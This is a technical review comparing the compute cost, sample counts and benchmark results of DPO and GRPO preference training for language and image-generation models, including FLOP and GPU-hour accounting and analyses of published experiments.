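With groups of eight, GRPO uses 80NL of computation per prompt. DPO with the best and worst of eight responses uses 32NL, of which 16NL is for generation, 4NL for the reference model and 12NL for training. GRPO therefore uses 2.5 times as much computation for the same number of responses. If both methods draw two responses, each uses 20NL. With 80NL, DPO could draw 32 candidates per prompt.

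Papers count different passes, so their FLOP totals are often not comparable. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only the training pass, at 6NL per response. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds generation, for a total of 8NL. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also gets 8NL, but by adding the reference and training passes, without counting generation separately.

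*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts 10NL per response without a reference model, because its training software recalculates the probability that the model gave each token at generation. GRPO needs that probability for its ratio ρ. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the generation and training programs can compute different values for it even with identical weights. A run with both the recalculation and a reference model takes 12NL per response.

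These choices change how expensive GRPO looks next to DPO, even though both methods generate eight responses in every row below.

| Passes counted | GRPO | DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 48NL | 12NL | 4.0 |
| Generation and training, with a reference model only for DPO | 64NL | 32NL | 2.0 |
| Generation, reference model and training | 80NL | 32NL | 2.5 |
| The same, with GRPO's recalculation | 96NL | 32NL | 3.0 |

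### What the approximations leave out

The formulas ignore the prompt, which makes little difference if the prompt is short. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts prompt tokens in training but not in generation, and its totals for GRPO imply that prompts added about 2% to the text. During generation, the model can process the prompt once for the whole group, but training usually processes it again with every response. A prompt as long as the response would therefore add 66NL to GRPO's computation and 18NL to DPO's, and raise the ratio from 2.5 to 2.9.

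The formulas also ignore attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, so the formulas underestimate the computation needed for long responses. The error can be small. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *EfficientRollout* that, late in a batch, multiplications by the model's parameters took about 90% of the time to generate each token, more than ten times as much as attention.

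A reward model can change the result much more. If it is as large as the model in training, scoring eight responses adds 16NL to both methods, bringing GRPO to 96NL and DPO to 48NL. DPO could then draw only 20 candidates with the computation GRPO uses for eight, because each extra candidate must also be scored. With a reward model ten times as large, it could draw ten. The figure of 32 therefore applies only when checking an answer takes almost no computation.

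Finally, the formulas assume that training includes every group and every pool. If a run skips unanimous ones, it still generates them but avoids the other passes. At a success rate of 0.1, 57% of groups of eight are mixed, so GRPO's average compute falls from 80NL to about 52NL and DPO's from 32NL to 25NL. Generation can then account for most of the total. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains agents on tasks with several steps, drops groups with equal rewards and reports that generation uses 89% of FLOPs, including the processing of input text.

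### Repeated passes and longer responses

DPO needs less compute relative to GRPO when it reuses its pairs. Generation takes 16NL and the reference model takes 4NL, both only once because the pairs and the reference model don't change. Training takes 12NL on each pass, so the total over three passes is 56NL per prompt. GRPO draws a new group on every pass and uses 240NL over three passes, 4.3 times as much. With 240NL, DPO could draw 100 candidates per prompt before its three training passes. If it instead redraws a pool of eight from the current model on every pass, it uses 96NL and the ratio returns to 2.5.

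Response length can matter as much as the number of responses. *CTRL* (2026) reports that, in GRPO-style runs with 128 responses per step, a model that reasons at length produced twelve times as many tokens as a base model. *History Rhymes* (2025) notes that responses also tend to get longer as training advances. If GRPO's responses average L tokens on the first pass, 1.5L on the second and 2L on the third, its computation rises from 240NL to 360NL, while DPO, with pairs from the starting model, still needs 56NL. The ratio rises to 6.4 with the same rollout counts.

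This growth in response length makes it hard to fix a budget in tokens or FLOPs before a run starts. Cheng and colleagues set their budget in rollouts because they could not predict how many tokens a model would produce. When they later converted their results to tokens, they reached similar conclusions about how to divide a budget. They checked this for GRPO-style runs with different group sizes. A comparison with offline DPO is more likely to be affected by the problem, because DPO's responses don't lengthen during training.

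### Why generation takes so much time

By the formulas, generation is 20% of GRPO's computation, or 25% without a reference model. Its share of the time is much larger. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed GRPO steps for a 14-billion-parameter model with groups of eight on 32 GPUs. On mathematics, generation took 72% of the time, scoring 5% and training 23%.

The model generates one token at a time. For each token, a GPU has to load the model's parameters from memory, and it then does relatively little arithmetic with them. Kim and colleagues use a standard approximation for the time this takes:

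$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{computing capacity}}\right)$$

When a GPU generates only a few responses at once, loading data takes longer than computing, and most of its computing capacity sits unused. When it generates many, it loads the parameters once to compute the next token of every response. In training, the whole response already exists, so the GPU can process its tokens in parallel.

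Online training makes the problem worse because responses finish at different times. In a synchronous run, the update waits for the longest response in the batch. In the tasks that Gao and colleagues measured, three-quarters of responses had no more than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. As the short responses finish, each load of the parameters serves fewer responses, and some GPUs become idle. In *TIDE* (2026), idle and inefficient GPU time took up 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step. In the traces of *BatchGen* (2026), the last few responses took 30–80% of generation time.

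Offline DPO mostly avoids waiting for slow responses. It can queue all its prompts at once, run large batches, and start a new response whenever one finishes. It therefore waits only once, at the end of the queue, while synchronous GRPO waits at every step.

The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on the workload, so a percentage measured in one run can't be assumed to hold for another. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% of step time with short responses and 58% with long reasoning, and cite earlier measurements from 70% to over 90%. In *History Rhymes*, the share was 84% for code and 91% for mathematics with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more.

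Asynchronous training reduces waiting by generating the next responses while the model trains on earlier ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested a design in which the generating GPUs never stop. They receive new weights after each update and continue their half-finished responses. This design reached about the same final accuracy as a more common asynchronous one but used less compute because GPUs were idle less. However, some of the text comes from an older version of the model, and Gao and colleagues argue that such delays often reduce accuracy. A comparison by time should therefore report how many updates GRPO's generating model lagged behind the model being trained.

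Software alone can change the time a run takes. Gao and colleagues' system starts more responses than it needs, keeps the first to finish, and moves prompts with long responses into separate rounds. It cut total training time by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 compared with veRL, a widely used training framework, with nearly the same accuracy. In its short rounds, it started 25% more prompts and 25% more responses per prompt, or 56% more responses in all. It therefore saved GPU time by generating more text and discarding some of it.

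### Tokens, GPU-hours and elapsed time

A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy. The GRPO run in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* took 5.71 hours of elapsed time on eight GPUs, or 45.7 GPU-hours.

The choice among these measures determines how many candidates DPO may draw. Gao and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate for mathematics. If one GRPO step with groups of eight takes 100 units of GPU time, generation takes 72, scoring 5 and training 23. DPO trains on a quarter as many responses, so its training should take about 6 units. If it draws its eight candidates in the same online loop, it takes about 83 units in total. GRPO then takes only 1.2 times as much GPU time as DPO, although it takes 2.5 times as many FLOPs. Suppose instead that DPO generates offline, and that large batches make generation three times as fast.

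| Quantity made equal | Candidates DPO can draw for GRPO's eight |
|---|---|
| Generated tokens or rollout FLOPs | 8 |
| GPU-hours, with online generation for both | about 10 |
| GPU-hours, with DPO's generation offline and three times as fast | about 26 |
| Total FLOPs | 32 |

The two GPU-hour rows are based on the assumption that the GPU time for generation is proportional to the number of responses. Extra responses may add proportionally less time, because they share the loading of the parameters and the wait for the longest response to finish.

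Rollout FLOPs are the FLOPs spent on generation. With the same model and responses of equal length, matching them means matching generated tokens or rollouts. Matching rollout FLOPs favours GRPO because it ignores the compute used to train on all eight responses. But if GRPO's responses grow longer during the run, matching tokens instead of rollouts gives DPO more samples. Matching total FLOPs favours DPO most, since generation accounts for few of the FLOPs but in practice takes most of the time. GPU-hours come closer to what a trainer pays, but they depend on the software and hardware. Khatri and colleagues report 100,000 GPU-hours for their largest run and the same number for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but they used Nvidia's GB200 chips and DeepSeek used the older H800.

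Comparing methods at equal elapsed time favours whichever can use more machines at once. Offline DPO's candidate responses don't depend on one another, so twice as many GPUs can generate them in about half the time. GRPO must finish each update before it can sample from the updated model, and extra GPUs can't make the longest response generate much faster. With enough machines, offline DPO could finish sooner than GRPO even if it used more GPU-hours.

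Some papers match more than one quantity. *SOPO* (2026) compares GRPO with its own method for detecting unsupported passages in text. A full run of 632 steps used 25.0 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ FLOPs) and 316 GPU-hours for SOPO, against 21.0 and 286 for GRPO. To match GRPO's budget, the paper took SOPO's model from step 531 for FLOPs and from step 571 for GPU-hours. SOPO led by 3.5 points when matched on FLOPs and 3.3 when matched on GPU-hours. The result is more convincing because it hardly depended on the measure, though the choice of both checkpoints assumes that every step uses the same amount of compute and time.

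*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* separates training cost from sampling cost. In one set of runs, it trained on 64 responses per prompt and varied the number sampled. In another, it sampled 12,288 responses per step and varied the number used for training. Doing the same with DPO and GRPO would show whether one method's lead comes from generating more responses or from training on more of them.

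### A good example of cost reporting

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports tokens, time and optimiser steps, as well as responses and evaluations, for its three methods, XPO, INPO and DENPO. Each iteration used 20,000 prompts on eight H100 GPUs.

| Cost per iteration | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Preference queries per prompt | not applicable | 10 | 8 |
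| Tokens | 100 million | 54 million | 68 million |
| Elapsed hours | 1.57 | 0.90 | 1.99 |
| GPU-hours | 12.5 | 7.2 | 15.9 |
| Optimiser steps | 217 | 109 | 311 |

DENPO takes 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as INPO for the same number of responses. It trains two models, one that learns and one that looks for informative responses, and makes almost three times as many updates. XPO generates the most tokens but takes less time than DENPO. The paper concludes that DENPO does not require substantially more resources than the other methods "in a variety of measures", which is hard to reconcile with its GPU-hours.

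Because the paper lists the compute each method used, it could also compare them at nearly equal compute. It extended INPO from three iterations to six, which brought its total to 45.9 GPU-hours, close to the 47.9 that DENPO used for three. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of another model and the results are adjusted for length, DENPO won 57.9% of comparisons and INPO 45.6%. But INPO had got worse with further training. Its best earlier checkpoint scored 54.0%, which reduces DENPO's lead from 12.3 points to 3.8. The comparison covers only one training run per method, and the number of updates still differed, with 658 for INPO and 934 for DENPO.

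A comparison of DPO and GRPO could use the same table, but it would need more rows for the number of responses that entered the loss, the size of any reward model, and the age of the responses used in updates.

### Tuning runs and reused data

Counting only a single run's compute leaves out the runs that came before it. Khatri and colleagues' whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as much as its largest run. Much of that went to comparing designs, so the total is not typical of tuning, but it shows that a final run may use only a small share of a project's compute.

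In the Nash study, tuning the step size changed which method won. The study tried four step sizes each for INPO and DENPO. With the default, INPO scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DENPO scored 52.0%. DENPO reached 58.3% at its best step size, while INPO did best with the default. If every setting took as many GPU-hours as the run in the table, three iterations at all four step sizes took about 86 GPU-hours for INPO and 191 for DENPO per repetition of the experiment.

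Tuning offline DPO takes much less computation than tuning GRPO because its training runs can reuse the same data. Suppose a trainer tries five values of β, which controls how closely the model stays to the reference. For each prompt, generating one pool of eight responses takes 16NL, the reference model takes 4NL, and five training runs take 60NL. The total is 80NL, the same as one GRPO run with groups of eight, whereas five GRPO runs take 400NL. Under the time estimate for mathematics, five DPO runs on one pool would take about 106 units, compared with 500 for five GRPO runs. Online DPO loses this advantage because each run has to generate its own responses.

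A trainer can equalise either the number of settings tried or the total computation used for tuning. Trying the same number of settings suits a comparison of the losses. Matching total computation is closer to the choice that someone with a fixed budget faces, and in this example it allows the trainer to try about five times as many settings for offline DPO.

Reports should count all the computation used to produce shared data at least once. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds the computation spent on building an offline dataset to the total of the method that uses it. In *sGPO*, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) sample eight responses per prompt before training to estimate the prompt's difficulty and choose a group size. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this sampling took 1.6 of the method's 8.9 exaFLOPs, while DAPO used 22.3. Leaving the sampling out of the total would raise the apparent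 saving from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. If several DPO runs share one pool, the clearest report gives the computation for the first run with generation included and for each further run without it.

### Score-against-cost curves

A comparison at one budget can depend on where the runs happened to stop. Measuring the score repeatedly during training and plotting it against cost shows more. Khatri and colleagues fit such curves with the formula

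$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R_C is the score after training with an amount of computation C, R_0 is the score before training, and A is the level that the score approaches as C grows. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the score has risen halfway from R_0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Which method scores higher can depend on the compute budget. For example, two hypothetical methods both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. The first approaches 50% and makes half of its gain in 100 GPU-hours, while the second approaches 60% but needs 400 GPU-hours for half of its gain. At 100 GPU-hours, the first leads by 35% to 28%. They are level at about 47% at 800 GPU-hours, and the second leads by 52% to 48% at 1,600.

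Gholipour and colleagues instead ask how much computation a method needs to first reach a given score. In the example, the faster method reaches 40% after 200 GPU-hours and the slower one after 400. Only the slower one reaches 55%, after 2,800 GPU-hours.

Curves from real experiments also cross. After one iteration, DENPO scored below INPO on AlpacaEval 2 although it had used more than twice as many GPU-hours, but after two iterations it scored higher. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that some methods that looked better at small budgets did worse at large ones.

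GRPO has a different curve of score against budget for each group size. Cheng and colleagues found that small groups improve quickly and then level off, while larger groups keep improving for longer. They draw the upper edge of all these curves, which gives the best score at each budget and the group size that achieves it. The best group size rises with the budget and then stops rising. Comparing DPO with GRPO at a single group size would test only one of these curves, and that group size may be a poor choice for the budget. A fairer comparison would use the upper edge for both methods, with DPO's drawn from runs with different pool sizes and numbers of passes.

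Offline DPO generates all its candidates before the first update, so when its score is plotted against computation or time, the curve stays flat at first and then rises quickly. A plot that starts counting at the first update leaves out this generation and understates how much computation or time DPO uses. Intermediate scores also need care because many runs lower the learning rate towards the end. A checkpoint from halfway through a long run may therefore score lower than a run planned for half the length.

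Extending a curve beyond the measured budgets is riskier than reading scores within them. Khatri and colleagues had some success predicting a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its first 50,000. But they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because the early scores made the fits unstable, and many DPO runs are far smaller than that. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its scores with two formulas, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed range well, so those data aren't enough to tell whether the method was approaching a limit.

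## What do comparisons with equal sample counts find?

In mathematics, GRPO's lead over DPO mostly disappears when DPO draws a similar number of responses from a similarly recent model. On open-ended requests and on images, each method wins some tests. However, the best-documented match in sample counts is on images, and most text comparisons leave some doubt about how many responses DPO generated.

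### DPO and GRPO in the same software

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO in one training program. For mathematics, they used about 257,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection, and a program checked the answers. For instruction following, they used 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and a reward model scored the responses.

GRPO drew eight responses to each mathematics problem. The main results report the scores for these groups of eight, and the appendix also lists results for groups of four and twelve. The paper gives no group size for GRPO on instruction following and no pool size for DPO on either task. DPO's pool in mathematics must have held more than two responses, because in one experiment Lanchantin and colleagues formed several pairs from a single pool.

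The share of skipped problems is further evidence of the pool size. About half of the mathematics problems in their combined run with chat yielded no pair, so about half of the pools were mixed. In Bay and Yearick's data for a Llama model of the same size, 41% of groups of four and 56% of groups of eight were mixed. The problems were different, but these figures are consistent with a pool of between four and eight responses. DPO therefore probably drew about as many responses as GRPO at each visit to a prompt, although the paper does not document this.

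In the table, s is again the number of updates between copies of the weights to the generator. GPT-4-1106 judged the answers for AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
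| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, the standard errors are 1.2 points for online DPO and 1.3 for GRPO, so the 0.6-point difference between their scores means little. These errors describe the variation between fifty sets of answers from the same trained model. Scores from a second training run might differ by more.

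The results for instruction following are less clear. Online DPO led GRPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval, while GRPO led by 3.9 points on Arena-Hard. When the two benchmarks swapped judges, online DPO led on both, by 3.7 to 5.1 points. The winner on Arena-Hard therefore depended on which model judged the answers, and the large gap on AlpacaEval is weak evidence that DPO is generally better at open-ended requests.

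These scores may also reflect different generation budgets. Lanchantin and colleagues ran the instruction training for 1,500 updates but tested the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on held-out prompts. One method's best checkpoint may have come much earlier than another's, after far fewer generated responses.

### Why the mathematics scores came out level

The tie in mathematics is less surprising than it looks, because the runs came close to the special case in which DPO and GRPO take the same step. Online DPO reset its reference at every update, and GRPO made one update per batch without dividing by response length or standard deviation. If k of the G responses to a problem are correct, and if DPO uses all the pairs, the steps are

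$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{k(G-k)}{G}\,(\bar v_{+} - \bar v_{-}), \qquad g_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar v_{+} - \bar v_{-})$$

As before, v̄₊ and v̄₋ are the average gradients for the correct and incorrect responses. The GRPO formula leaves out GRPO's small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The DPO formula also gives the average step when DPO uses one random pair.

The two methods therefore differ only in how much weight they give to each problem. With eight responses, GRPO's multiplier is 2 when four are correct and 0.875 when only one is, while DPO's stays the same. The similar scores suggest that this difference mattered little here. They are weaker evidence about DPO with a fixed reference or GRPO with the normalisations in its original formula.

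For instruction following, the two loss functions differed more. DPO's reference stayed fixed, and its pairs matched the best response with the worst, while GRPO used the scores of all its responses. This may be why the two methods' results differed more on these tasks, with DPO ahead on some and GRPO on others.

### Newer responses or more of them?

Offline DPO scored 5.0 points below online DPO on Math500 and 29.9 points below on AlpacaEval. Online DPO's lead could come from newer responses or from more of them.

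In mathematics, the difference between the numbers of responses generated by offline and online DPO was probably small. With 64 problems per update, one pass over the training set takes about 4,000 updates. Each problem comes up only once during that pass, so both methods generate the same number of responses. The paper does not give the length of the mathematics runs, so they may have gone beyond one pass. It reports a limit of 15,000 updates for the runs on combined data, and a mathematics run of that length would have made fewer than four passes.

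The semi-online runs changed the age of the responses but not their number. With s at 100, the generating model lagged the trained model by up to 99 updates, yet DPO scored 58.9% on Math500. It lost about five points only when the generator never received new weights. In a single pass, fewer responses could not have caused that loss.

The comparison is also flawed because, in mathematics, offline DPO kept its reference model fixed while the online and semi-online versions updated theirs. Some of the five points could come from updating the reference, which lets the model drift further from its starting point. Keeping the reference fixed in every run would have risked the collapse into very short answers that Lanchantin and colleagues saw in online DPO.

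For instruction following, the reference was fixed in every run, but the number of responses may have differed greatly. One pass over the 1,000 prompts took 32 updates, so 1,500 updates made about 47 passes. If DPO used pools of eight, online training would have generated about 376,000 responses. If offline DPO generated one pool per prompt in advance, it would have needed only 8,000 responses and trained on the same pairs about 47 times. Offline DPO's worse results could come from old responses, too few responses, or overfitting to a small set of pairs.

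The offline runs may also have kept sampling new responses from the starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the responses generated during mathematics training, or how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply in every run except offline DPO. They explain that a fall in that run would have gone undetected, because its responses did not come from the current model. This suggests that the generator kept running with its original weights. If the instruction runs worked the same way, online and offline DPO generated equal numbers of responses, and the 29.9 points are an effect of how fresh the responses were. But elsewhere the paper describes offline DPO as training on responses generated beforehand, which suggests that the offline runs did not sample new ones.

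The semi-online instruction runs are inconclusive. They generated as many responses as online DPO at every stage, but from slightly older models. With s at 10, DPO kept 95% of the online method's gain over offline DPO on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard. With s at 5, it kept 85% on AlpacaEval and 95% on Arena-Hard. These figures show no steady relation between model age and score. With s at 100, each set of weights would have generated responses for about three passes over the prompts, and Lanchantin and colleagues found training too unstable to use.

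The runs are good evidence that offline DPO's deficit in mathematics comes mainly from old responses, but they don't establish the cause for instruction following. If old responses are the main problem, DPO may not need continuous sampling to fix it. For this reason, Verma and Ravindran (2026) put a short GRPO run before offline DPO in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*

### Larger groups and more pairs

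The results for different group sizes show how much an unequal budget could distort a comparison. These are the scores after GRPO training on mathematics:

| Responses per problem | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.7 | 37.7 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |
| 12 | 57.6 | 38.4 | 32.2 |

Increasing GRPO's group size from four responses to eight raised its Math500 score by 2.4 points, four times the difference between GRPO and online DPO. Increasing it from eight to twelve brought no further gain on any of the three tests. A comparison of online DPO with GRPO at four responses would have shown DPO ahead by 3.0 points, and a reader might have attributed that lead to DPO's loss function. Even with four responses, GRPO scored 2.0 points higher than offline DPO.

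In the same setting, DPO earned the same reward on held-out problems whether its loss used only two responses from each pool or was averaged over all pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues also added GRPO's loss to this all-pairs loss, with a weight of 0.01 or 0.001, and again saw no substantial difference. That test was unlikely to reveal much, because when the reference is up to date, adding GRPO's loss makes the step longer without changing its direction. For a group with four correct responses out of eight, the formulas above give a step size of 0.05 for DPO at the β of 0.1 that they used, and 0.02 for GRPO at a weight of 0.01.

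Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *GroupDPO* about using more responses in the loss. In their offline tests, a reward model ranked several models' responses to each prompt, and the eight best and eight worst formed a group of sixteen. Ordinary DPO trained on one random pair from the group, while four other losses, including the all-pairs loss, used the whole group. All four did better than single-pair DPO on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on groups of eight.

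Both kinds of run could draw on the same sixteen responses, so the gain required no extra generation. The runs that gained had more text in the loss, an advantage GRPO also normally has over DPO. Leng and colleagues report that using several responses also helped when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model online on mathematics.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Leng and colleagues normally added a term that directly raises the likelihood of the good responses, and they found it essential for stable training with groups. A run on the whole group could apply this term to eight good responses, while a single-pair run could apply it to only one. Part of the gain may therefore come from ordinary supervised learning on more good examples, but probably not all of it, because training on the good responses alone did worse than the group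 losses. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a similar term and saw no benefit, which they attributed to the likelihood of chosen responses not falling much in their runs anyway.

Using all the responses removes much of DPO's saving in computation. By the approximations used for GRPO, an all-pairs run takes 10NL per response for generation, the reference model and training. A straightforward implementation also keeps intermediate results for the whole group in memory, and Leng and colleagues ran out of GPU memory at their main settings. They instead calculated how strongly the loss should raise or lower each response's probability, then trained on the responses separately with these weights. This gives the same gradient but needs another forward pass, which takes about 2NL per response. A researcher can therefore match GRPO's number of responses and the amount of text in its loss, but DPO then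 takes at least as much computation as GRPO.

### Text comparisons that favour GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger lead for GRPO in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on NuminaMath problems and tested it on three benchmarks. Their version of DPO was iterative, meaning it sampled new responses from intermediate checkpoints. They also tested RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and RAFT++, which adds the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses.

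| Method | Math500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |

GRPO's lead over iterative DPO averages 7.5 points, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from Minerva Math. GRPO and the two versions of RAFT drew four responses per problem and ran in the same software, but the DPO run used a different codebase. If DPO sampled only between iterations, its responses were also older than GRPO's for much of the training. The 7.5-point lead therefore does not measure the difference between the two losses at equal sample counts.

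The comparison between GRPO and RAFT comes closer to using equal sample counts. When both methods used four responses per problem, RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO, although it ignored every incorrect response. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it came within 0.8 points. GRPO's use of incorrect responses therefore added little to its final accuracy. On the Qwen model, RAFT++ scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT. Changing how a method handles slightly old responses can evidently make half as much difference as the gap between GRPO and iterative DPO.

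Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms Reinforce, a simpler method that does not compare responses within a group, mostly because GRPO learns nothing from problems on which every response is wrong. DPO also leaves out these problems, so leaving them out can't explain why GRPO would outperform DPO.

GRPO also outperformed online DPO in a test with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a conversational model already in public use, compared a model trained with GRPO's loss against one trained with online DPO. Both started from the same checkpoint and had the same training data. The GRPO model scored 1.52% higher than the DPO model on a measure of how widely people engaged with it. *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that GRPO benefited from the scores of all the generated responses.

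That explanation is plausible for graded scores, because a DPO pair discards the size of the difference and the scores of the responses in between. But the test did not isolate this factor, for instance by training DPO on all pairs. Two online runs with the same training data may also generate different numbers of responses. Engagement is a different measure from answer quality, so the result does not contradict online DPO's better scores on AlpacaEval.

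### Four images per prompt for each method

In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) deliberately matched the number of samples for DPO and GRPO. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image one token at a time, much as a language model generates text, so both methods can use their ordinary losses.

Each method had 5,600 prompts and generated four images per prompt. GRPO used all four as a group. DPO generated its images before training and paired the highest-reward image for each prompt with the lowest-reward one. With a reward model called HPS, DPO took 2.99 GPU-hours, about half of them for generation, and GRPO took 2.92. A second GRPO pass would have added over two hours for generation and scoring alone, so GRPO probably made one pass. If so, each method generated about 22,400 images.

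Although the sample counts were equal, all of DPO's images came from the starting model, while GRPO's came from the model as it improved. If samples from a more recent version of the model help with images as they do with text, this difference favoured GRPO.

Tong and colleagues tested five sources of reward. HPS and ImageReward are models trained on human rankings of images. UnifiedReward and the fine-tuned ORM are larger models that can answer questions about an image, and the metric reward comes from the benchmark's own scoring tools. The in-domain benchmark, T2I-CompBench, has detailed prompts like those used in training. The out-of-domain benchmark, GenEval, has short prompts that begin with "a photo of".

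| Reward | GRPO, in-domain | DPO, in-domain | GRPO, out-of-domain | DPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 53.11 | 55.10 | – | – |
| Metric reward | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

Tong and colleagues found that DPO did better in-domain with all five rewards, by an average of 5.0 points. GRPO did better out-of-domain with all four rewards they tested there, by an average of 1.25 points. They report no repeated runs, but finding the same method ahead with every reward in a setting is better evidence than any single gap.

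DPO's largest in-domain lead came with the metric reward, where training and testing used the same scoring tools. This suggests DPO was better at raising whatever its reward measured. With HPS and ImageReward, DPO scored slightly below the untrained model on GenEval, so some of what it learned did not carry over to other prompts. On GenEval, GRPO was better with every reward at producing the right number of objects and putting them in the right positions, while DPO was better at giving each object the right colour.

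GRPO's lower in-domain score and its advantage out of domain may partly reflect less training. In an experiment that repeated the training with an updated reference, three further rounds with HPS raised GRPO's in-domain score from 50.49 to 51.45 and lowered its out-of-domain score from 79.18 to 78.21. Its in-domain score was still 2.45 points below the one DPO reached after its first round, so more training of the same kind would not have closed the gap, though a higher learning rate might have.

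On GenEval, generating four images per prompt gave higher scores when done at test time than when done in training with either DPO or GRPO. Tong and colleagues used the untrained model to generate four images for each test prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which gave scores between 82.14 and 84.49. Every trained model scored lower in the main comparison. However, the trained models need only one image per request, so they take less computation to use after training.

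### From four images to sixteen

Tong and colleagues then raised the number of images per prompt for both methods, with HPS as the reward.

| Images per prompt | GRPO, in-domain | DPO, in-domain | GRPO, out-of-domain | DPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| 8 | 51.06 | 55.17 | 80.29 | 79.2 |
| 12 | 51.85 | 54.39 | 78.99 | 77.84 |
| 16 | 51.99 | 52.85 | 78.50 | 75.30 |

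The paper's table lists 55.17 as DPO's out-of-domain score with eight images, but that is DPO's in-domain score. The six category scores in the same row average 79.2. The 1.52% rise over the untrained model, reported in the text, also gives 79.2.

GRPO's in-domain score kept rising as the groups grew, but by only 1.5 points in total. DPO with four images scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO with sixteen, so giving GRPO four times as many images would not have reversed the ranking on this benchmark. At equal counts, DPO's lead shrank from 4.1 points with eight images to 0.9 with sixteen. The size of the gap can therefore depend on which common sample count is chosen.

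Tong and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of images is best for DPO and that too many introduce bias. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that pairing best with worst can do harm in large pools. But DPO's peak at eight images comes from a single category of the benchmark, spatial relations. Its score there rose from 25.29 with four images to 36.44 with eight, then fell to 25.93 with sixteen. Its scores in the other five categories all fell slightly between four and eight images. Without spatial relations, DPO's average would have been 59.6 with four images, 58.9 with eight, 59.0 with twelve and 58.2 with sixteen.

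The initial score for spatial relations also looks unusually low, since DPO scored between 30 and 41 in that category with the other four rewards. It may reflect one unlucky run. The decline at sixteen images is more credible because it also appears out-of-domain, where DPO scored about four points lower than it did with eight images.

The same low score affects two other tests. Doubling the number of training prompts raised DPO's in-domain average by 0.22 points, and a second round of training on newly generated images raised it by 1.17. Each took about six GPU-hours in total. The whole gain in each case again came from spatial relations, and the average of the other categories fell, so the results are weak evidence that newer samples help more than additional prompts for the same compute. DPO's lead over GRPO is more secure, because even without spatial relations it was 5.1 points with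 four images per prompt and 2.0 with sixteen.

### How far the image results apply to text

Janus-Pro generates images as a sequence of tokens, so DPO and GRPO work on images in the same way as on text. But image and text generation differ in ways that matter for sample counts.

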